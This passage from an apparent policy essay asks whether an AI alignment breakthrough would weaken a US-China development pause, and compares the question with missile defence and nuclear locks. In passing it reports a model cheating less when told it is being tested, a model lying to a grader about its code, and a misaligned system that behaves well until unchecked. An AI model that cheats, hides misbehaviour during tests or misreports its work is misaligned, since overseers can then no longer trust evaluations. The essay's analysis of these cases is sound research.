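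A small outside experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with an incentive to cheat. Fable 5.2, the same model as Mythos 5.2 but with stricter safeguards, cheated 34 per cent of the time, and 7 per cent when a line at the start of the task said that it was a test of behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

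The same post describes what a false breakthrough might look like. Fable 5.2 seemed to cheat so rarely on peralice's wider set of tests that peralice briefly thought Anthropic might have solved this kind of cheating. The few cases the automatic grader had marked as cheating looked like grader errors, but on closer inspection, the model had lied about what was in its code.

A model that passes every test may be aligned, or it may be misaligned and good at recognising tests. How strongly a pass supports alignment depends on how often a misaligned model would also pass. Suppose that the developer and the rival are both 50 per cent sure at first that a method works, and that an aligned model always passes. If the developer thinks a misaligned model would pass only one time in ten, a pass makes the developer 91 per cent sure. If the rival thinks a misaligned model would pass nine times in ten,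 the same pass makes the rival only 53 per cent sure. In the earlier example, the developer would leave the pause and the rival would race too, although both had seen the same result and neither had reasoned badly.

### From present models to superintelligence

Even perfect tests of today's models would not show how risky a more capable system will be, because risk depends on both how often a system misbehaves and how much harm it can do when it does. *Section 4a*, an online summary of part of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, notes that the company called the model its best aligned so far and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment risk. The model misbehaved less often than its predecessors but could do more damage. If a new system misbehaves a tenth as often but can do a hundred times as much harm each time, the expected harm is ten times greater.

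Much of the case for each new model also depends on its predecessors. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its argument about misalignment on eight main claims, one of which draws partly on experience with earlier Anthropic models. It also lists ways the argument could fail, including a sudden change in capabilities or behaviour as models grow. For Mythos 5.2, the company mainly explained what had changed since the last assessment. thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reports that the model's greater ability weakened several of the claims, though Anthropic thought its conclusion still had more than enough support. thezvi tentatively agrees, but worries that a company can dismiss one small change after another until the original argument no longer holds. The step from present models to superintelligence would be the largest such change, and experience with weaker systems would be least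 useful as evidence there.

For the same reason, there may never be a breakthrough that a rival could identify. In the worked example, the owner should pause until its estimate of the risk falls below about 6.5 per cent, and then race. Suppose the estimate starts at 15 per cent and falls by two points a year. After four years it is 7 per cent and the owner still prefers to pause, but a year later it is 5 per cent and the owner prefers to race. The rival would have nothing to react to, because it cannot see the estimate and the fifth year's research was no more impressive than the research in earlier years.

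Developers themselves may notice such a shift late. In a filing for investors that thezvi quotes, Anthropic says it has failed to identify a significant acceleration in its own development until after it had occurred, and may do so again. METR estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 2.3, which straddles the threshold of two in Anthropic's safety policy. The company first judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, then announced a day after the release that the threshold had been met, based on what it expected from future models. If a company with full access to its own records finds this hard to judge, a foreign intelligence service would do worse. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes and missiles, so rivals are likely to judge the balance of power differently. Alignment should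 be harder still to judge, since even a model's developers must infer it.

Gradual progress helps a pause because it gives scientists on both sides time to check each other's work and makes a single alarming headline less likely. A sudden breakthrough, such as a theory of how to read any system's goals, would give the rival a specific claim and a date to respond to, but much less time. The hardest case may be slow progress in a country that has stopped publishing, because a rival can only guess how far the estimate of the risk has fallen.

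### The disclosure dilemma

The owner of a promising method therefore has to decide what to reveal. If it publishes, it reassures its rival that an accident is less likely, and both countries can use the method. But the rival also learns that the owner may now be able to race safely.

Keeping an alignment breakthrough secret invites the rival to assume the worst. Between rivals in a pause, silence may suggest success. A government without a breakthrough would like to say so and calm its rival, so one that says nothing appears to have something to hide. In a market, by contrast, buyers usually treat a seller's silence about quality as a bad sign, because a seller with good results would show them. Denying a breakthrough does not help much either, because nobody can prove that they have not discovered something. A laboratory that had published its alignment results for years and then stopped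 would attract the most suspicion, even if it stopped because its researchers had run out of ideas.

Claims that alignment is going badly are suspect too, since a government that wanted its rival to stay paused would have good reason to make them. Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence than words. Anthropic's delay to pretraining, which it may extend beyond January if it is not satisfied with its progress, gives competitors time they could exploit, and the company has moved dozens of employees from building new models to security and monitoring. But its shares rose by 8 per cent, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, so an official in Beijing could doubt that the delay had hurt the company much.

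Governments could avoid part of the dilemma by treating good and bad news differently. Reports of accidents and failed methods make racing look more dangerous to everybody, and they give the rival some reason to trust later reports. The two governments could agree to exchange bad news immediately and in detail, leaving out security weaknesses, and to handle successes through a slower joint process. Companies would be reluctant to report bad news about their own products because it is embarrassing and may bring lawsuits, so they would need protection or a legal duty to report it.

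### What proof a suspicious rival could accept

The strongest evidence would be a result that the rival had reproduced itself. Chen and colleagues have released their code and tests, and the models their agents improved are freely available, some of them from Chinese companies. A laboratory in Beijing could therefore check most of the results by repeating the experiment, except for the trial on the early version of Claude Opus 4.8, because only Anthropic has that model. Letting a rival replicate a result also means giving it the method, which the owner may not want to share.

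A blind trial might convince China that an American alignment method works without revealing the method. Chinese researchers would train a set of models, plant hidden goals in some of them, and keep a sealed record of which. American researchers would then try to find the hidden goals and remove them. If they succeeded repeatedly, China would know that the method worked on those models. But planted goals may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident. The Americans would also learn something about how China trains its models.

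To check a particular system, inspectors would need to run tests of their own choosing, without warning, and examine its internal activity and training records. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos 5.2 before its release, as did two other outside groups, METR and Frontier Design, according to Help Net Security. This is better than a company testing its own model, and METR has questioned how Anthropic argues its case while agreeing that the risk is low, as thezvi notes. But Beijing is unlikely to accept the word of a British agency and an American organisation on a matter of national survival. It would want Chinese inspectors present, and Washington would fear that they would steal the model. The two sides could run agreed tests in a sealed facility on neutral ground, using equipment that both had examined, and let only the results out. They would also need a way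 to confirm that the system tested was the one in use.

Developers could provide evidence that tests cannot by lodging with both governments a forecast of how their next, more capable model would behave and what would go wrong with it. The agents in the August experiment had to do something similar on a smaller scale, describing their method before each training run in a document they could not change once they saw the result. A method whose forecasts about stronger models kept proving correct would earn more trust than one whose results were only explained afterwards. Building such a record would take several generations of models, and there might be no new ones during a pause.

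None of this could show that a method would work on a superintelligence, because the only direct test is to build one. None of it would settle whose goals the system would serve, either. A rival could reasonably accept only evidence about the next step up in capability, from tests that it had helped design, on a system that neither government could use alone.

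## What missile defence and shared nuclear safety devices suggest

During the Cold War, the United States worked on two technologies to make itself safer, and they had opposite effects on the Soviet Union. A missile shield would have protected Americans from Soviet retaliation, and the Soviet Union treated it as a bid for superiority. Coded locks on nuclear weapons made unauthorised use less likely, and the United States wanted the Soviet Union to have them too. An alignment breakthrough should undermine a pause if it is more like a missile shield, but if it is more like a lock, two rivals might share it and both be safer.

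### Why a shield can threaten a rival

Each superpower deterred the other by being able to retaliate after an attack. A missile defence system weakens the rival's ability to retaliate, even if the country that owns it has no plans to attack.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two states have 1,000 missiles each and that a surprise attack by the first would destroy 900 of the second's. The second state could still fire 100 missiles back, which is enough to deter an attack. Now suppose the first state builds a shield that can stop 90 missiles. Against an all-out attack the shield is nearly useless, because 910 missiles get through. But if the first state strikes first, only ten of the second's remaining 100 get through. The shield is therefore most useful to a state that strikes first, and a nervous rival will notice this. The rival's obvious remedy is to build more missiles. If it doubles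 its force to 2,000 and the surprise attack still destroys nine in ten, 200 survive and 110 get through.

The two governments accepted this reasoning in the preamble to the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, where they agreed that limits on defences would help to curb the race in offensive weapons and make nuclear war less likely (*Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, 1972). The treaty allowed each country to defend only two sites, and they reduced this to one in 1974. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017), an American advocacy group, credits the treaty with helping to make later cuts in nuclear arsenals possible. However, both countries kept adding strategic warheads for more than a decade after signing the treaty.

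### Reagan's offer to share

In March 1983 President Reagan announced a plan for a missile defence system, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). He disliked a peace that depended on threatening to kill millions of civilians, and he seems to have believed that missile defence would be good for everyone.

The Strategic Defense Initiative dominated Reagan's meeting with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at Reykjavik in October 1986. On the first afternoon, according to the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), Reagan offered a treaty that would commit the United States to share the benefits of missile defence as both sides eliminated their ballistic missiles. Gorbachev said he could not take the offer seriously, because the United States would not let the Soviet Union have oil-drilling equipment or even milk factories. Giving away its high technology,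 he said, would be "a second American Revolution". Reagan answered that he would give up the project if he thought others would not benefit, but Gorbachev doubted that the president knew what the project contained.

Reagan made two better arguments, but neither persuaded Gorbachev. He recalled that after 1945 the United States alone had nuclear weapons and could have dictated to the whole world, but did not. The next morning, according to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), he added that his country would share the research out of self-interest, because a defence that everyone had would not threaten anyone.

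An American president who offered to share an alignment method might get the same answer. Beijing could ask why a government that restricts China's remote access to AI chips would hand over something far more valuable. Reagan was also promising technology that did not exist yet, so he could not prove his good faith by sharing any of it. This counts against the earlier suggestion that governments should agree to disclose alignment results before anyone has a breakthrough, because a promise made that early is easier to doubt, even though it is easier to make. Laboratories could reduce the doubt by sharing smaller results from the start, which Reagan's engineers had little chance to do.

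In *The Reykjavik File*, Savranskaya and Blanton (2006) think that if Gorbachev had accepted Reagan's offer, the American military and foreign policy establishment would probably have objected furiously, while the public in both countries would have supported the deal. Gorbachev might therefore have been right to doubt that the technology would ever arrive, even if he was wrong about Reagan's sincerity.

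### The word that ended the summit

The US State Department's *Reykjavik (Reagan-Gorbachev) Summit 4th session* (1986) records that, in the last session, Reagan said it would be fine with him to eliminate all nuclear weapons, Gorbachev agreed, and Secretary of State George Shultz added, "Let's do it." Both leaders were also willing to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years, but Gorbachev insisted that SDI research stay in the laboratory during that time, and Reagan refused.

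Reagan could not see why anybody would object to SDI once the weapons it was meant to stop no longer existed. He thought of it as insurance against cheating, or against a future madman with a bomb, and compared it to keeping gas masks after a ban on chemical weapons. Gorbachev thought that tests in space could produce a system able to destroy Soviet nuclear forces while both sides were disarming. He also said he opposed any agreement with a winner and a loser, because the loser would later try to undermine it.

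This is close to premises 4 and 5 of the argument that an alignment breakthrough would weaken a pause. A rival that expects the other side to gain superiority trusts the agreement less, even though nobody has broken it. The insurance argument also has a close parallel, since supporters of alignment research during a pause say that it would limit the damage if the pause failed. A rival might see the same research as preparation for leaving the pause.

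A pause might usefully borrow Gorbachev's proposal to allow laboratory research on missile defence but forbid testing outside the laboratory. This would let scientists learn while forbidding the step that would most alarm the other side. For AI, it would mean permitting alignment research on weak models but forbidding anyone to apply the results to a much more capable one. A laboratory limit works less well for alignment, because a missile shield has to leave the laboratory before anyone can rely on it, whereas research on weak models might be enough to convince a government that it could race safely.

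### Evidence that the shield mattered less than people feared

Gorbachev did not always describe SDI as a mortal threat. On the first afternoon he said it was not a military concern at present, and that the Soviet response would be "asymmetrical", meaning Moscow would not build a shield of its own. He was more worried about having to persuade his people and allies to accept disarmament while the ABM Treaty was collapsing. According to Savranskaya and Blanton, his scientists had told him that extra warheads and decoys could defeat a shield easily and cheaply. But a negotiator has reason to play down a weakness, and after the talks failed Gorbachev publicly accused Washington of using SDI to seek military superiority.

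Moscow's later actions are better evidence. On 30 October, less than three weeks after the summit, the Politburo discussed a softer position that would permit tests in the air and at ground sites but not in space. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped making a treaty on intermediate-range missiles conditional on limits to SDI. He and Reagan signed that treaty in December, so the fear of a missile shield had only delayed an agreement.

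Historians disagree about SDI's larger effect. Podvig (2017), in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, used official Soviet documents to show that SDI caused serious concern but was not decisive in advancing arms control. Podvig (2013) also points out that it never produced a workable defence and that it led the Soviet Union to start several new missile projects in the mid-1980s. Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, has always felt that the programme played some part in ending the Cold War, according to the introduction to Yonas's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*. He had a personal stake in the programme, but he could be partly right without contradicting Podvig, since SDI could have put pressure on the Soviet leadership without advancing arms control.

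The most ambitious disarmament talks of the Cold War collapsed over SDI, a missile shield that nobody had built and that Soviet scientists expected to fail. Soviet leaders did not have to believe SDI worked to object to what a determined and richer rival might achieve in ten years. This is the most worrying part of the history for the prospects of a pause, and it supports the earlier suggestion that a rival may react badly to an alignment breakthrough even if it doubts that the method works.

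President George W. Bush gave formal notice on 13 December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. Russia called the decision a mistake but said it did not feel threatened. In the month before the withdrawal took effect, the two countries signed a treaty to make deep cuts in their deployed strategic warheads. At the time, this looked like good evidence that the old fear of missile defences had been exaggerated.

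The reaction may just have been slow. In 2018 President Putin unveiled several weapons designed to get past American defences and presented them as an answer to the US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. China had more reason to worry than Russia in 2002, because only about 20 of its missiles could reach the continental United States. The United States went on to deploy 44 interceptors, a shield small enough for Russia to ignore because it had thousands of warheads. China has since built up its nuclear forces considerably, though analysts also give several other reasons for this. Similarly, an alignment breakthrough might alarm a rival far behind in AI more than one that could soon catch up.

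### The locks that Washington wanted Moscow to have

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that stops anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without permission from a higher authority. In 1962, President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe, partly because allied troops had physical access to some of the weapons. An unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed as many Americans as a deliberate one, so the United States had a selfish reason to want Soviet weapons locked too.

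In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding asks when a state will help a rival in this way. He compares American decisions about four countries:

- The Soviet Union learned about the locks in the early 1960s, when American officials deliberately talked about them in public. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described them in a speech in Michigan. Soviet engineers went on to develop locks of their own.
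- Russia received much more help after the Soviet Union collapsed. Scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories visited each other and worked together for years on protecting warheads and nuclear material.
- China's weapons scientists began exchanges with American laboratories in the 1990s and were interested in the locks. Washington was afraid of revealing how its warheads worked, and the exchanges ended amid accusations that China had stolen American designs.
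- Pakistan accepted American training and security equipment after the attacks of September 2001. The United States held back its advanced locks, for legal reasons and to protect its designs, and Pakistani officers feared that American devices might contain a hidden switch to disable their weapons.

Ding's explanation depends on how complex the technology is. A rival can copy a simple device once it knows the idea, so a speech may be enough. More advanced locks are built deep into a warhead, so engineers have to discuss the warhead itself to help with them, and much of what they know comes from experience and is hard to write down. Sharing that knowledge requires long contact between the two countries' scientists, who must trust each other enough to talk while taking care not to reveal a design. American and Russian scientists had time to build such a relationship, but the exchanges with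 China ended before one could form.

Trager (2022) writes in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* that the United States shared the technology with the Soviet Union, though it seems to have shared mainly the idea. He suggests that similar devices could one day support rules for AI, for instance by stopping people from turning commercial AI into weapons. But he expects this to happen once countries have agreed on standards, so the devices would help to enforce an existing agreement.

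The cases suggest that governments could share some alignment research quite easily. A general finding, such as a new way to catch a model lying, could spread through a published paper. A method that worked only when used by people who had trained the largest models would be harder to share, like an advanced lock on a nuclear weapon, because explaining it might mean explaining how to build the models. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws on the example of the locks to suggest that it may be safer for Washington to avoid technical cooperation with Beijing and focus on incident reporting and procedures for managing risk. The incident channel that the two governments announced in September 2026 fits this advice, but it would not give China an American alignment method or convince China that one worked.

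RAND also stresses that past contact between experts makes later cooperation possible, but American and Chinese nuclear experts now have little contact. The two countries opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing about ten years ago, but their rivalry has since derailed official work on nuclear security. Unofficial talks continue, and experts from both sides met at the centre in July 2026, according to NTI (2026), an American nuclear security non-profit. If AI scientists started building trust only after a breakthrough, they would probably be too late.

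### Whether safer weapons encouraged deployment

Locks on nuclear weapons might make a government more willing to station them in risky places, just as an alignment method might make it more willing to build risky AI systems. The American weapons in Europe offer some support for this. In 1960, members of Congress who had visited NATO bases were alarmed by how loosely the United States guarded its bombs there. Locks let Washington answer that criticism without bringing the bombs home, and by the late 1960s it had about 7,000 nuclear weapons in Europe. But NATO had wanted large numbers of weapons there before they had locks, so the locks may only have made an existing policy easier to defend.

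Accidents give clearer evidence, because they show how the United States responded when its weapons proved unsafe. For much of the 1960s it kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air so that a surprise attack could not catch them all on the ground. One crashed in Spain in 1966 and another in Greenland in 1968, and both crashes scattered radioactive material. After the second, the United States stopped flying nuclear weapons on these patrols. The crashes were not the only reason, since the patrols were expensive and missiles had made them less necessary. But the patrols might well have lasted longer if the bombs had been safer.

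In both cases, safety affected where and how the United States kept its weapons, but not whether it built them. Neither superpower stopped building because its weapons might go off by accident. Governments in 2026 have likewise raced to build AI despite the dangers they acknowledge. We can therefore learn little from the locks about what happens when fear of an accident is the main thing stopping a government from building, as it might be during a pause.

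### How closely an alignment breakthrough matches

| | Missile shield | Nuclear locks | Alignment breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Danger it reduces** | Retaliation against the owner | Unauthorised use of the owner's weapons | Loss of control of the owner's AI |
| **Who benefits** | The owner, at the rival's expense | Both sides | Both sides from fewer accidents, but only the owner from a usable superintelligence |
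| **Can the owner share it without giving away capability?** | Hardly | The basic idea, but not advanced designs | Some general findings, but perhaps not the best methods |
| **Can the rival inspect it?** | Radars and space tests, but not laboratory work | Only with the owner's help | Published methods, but only on weaker systems |

The danger that alignment reduces is much more like the danger that locks on nuclear weapons reduce, because both dangers threaten the rival's citizens as well as the owner's. Missile defence instead removed a vulnerability that the rival wanted the owner to have.

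But the locks on nuclear weapons had little effect on the balance of power. Each superpower already had working weapons and could still destroy the other. During a pause, neither country would have a superintelligence, and an alignment breakthrough could make one worth building for the first time. If the country that built it then used it to dominate its rival, the rival would be worse off in much the way Moscow feared from SDI. The comparison with locks is therefore strongest when the rival can still deter that country, either with nuclear weapons or by threatening to disable its data centres, as in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

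The locks were also unusually easy to share because Washington asked for nothing in return. Soviet officials could copy the idea without anyone having to admit that the two sides had cooperated. The knowledge-sharing pact discussed earlier, by contrast, requires the laggard to give up a whole line of research. China could accept a published alignment method on the same terms as the locks, but a method that came with an obligation to keep the pause would be much harder to accept.

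Inspection worked best for missile defence because the equipment was so large. In 1983 American satellites found a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. Reagan complained about it repeatedly at Reykjavik, and Soviet officials admitted in 1989 that it broke the ABM Treaty. Alignment methods have no large equipment for satellites to find, so a treaty modelled on the ABM Treaty would have to limit data centres instead.

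### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

A government that received a lock for its nuclear weapons could be far more confident in it than a government that received an alignment method, even if both donors were honest. The lock has to defeat a thief or a rogue officer, but the weapon has no goals and does not work against the lock. Engineers can also test the lock on the same kind of weapon that it will protect. A misaligned superintelligence might work against its safeguards and behave well until it no longer had to.

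The Soviet Union also had a way to respond to American missile defences, whereas China might have no comparable response to an American alignment breakthrough. If American defences improved, Moscow could restore its ability to retaliate by adding missiles and decoys. An alignment breakthrough would remove the United States' fear of its own AI, and China would have no way to restore that fear. China's main options would be to race or to threaten the American project, and either would end or endanger the pause.

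Above all, neither superpower expected to lose the nuclear race permanently. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb only four years after Hiroshima, although it took another two decades to match American forces. When Gorbachev rejected SDI, he could wait to see whether the shield worked, because Soviet engineers would have had years to respond while the United States deployed it in space. Reagan's point about the American monopoly is also less comforting, because the United States had few bombs in the late 1940s and could not easily have used them to rule the Soviet Union. It may have restrained itself partly out of weakness. Chinese leaders who feared permanent subordination would have reason to act sooner, and on weaker evidence, than Moscow did over missile defence.
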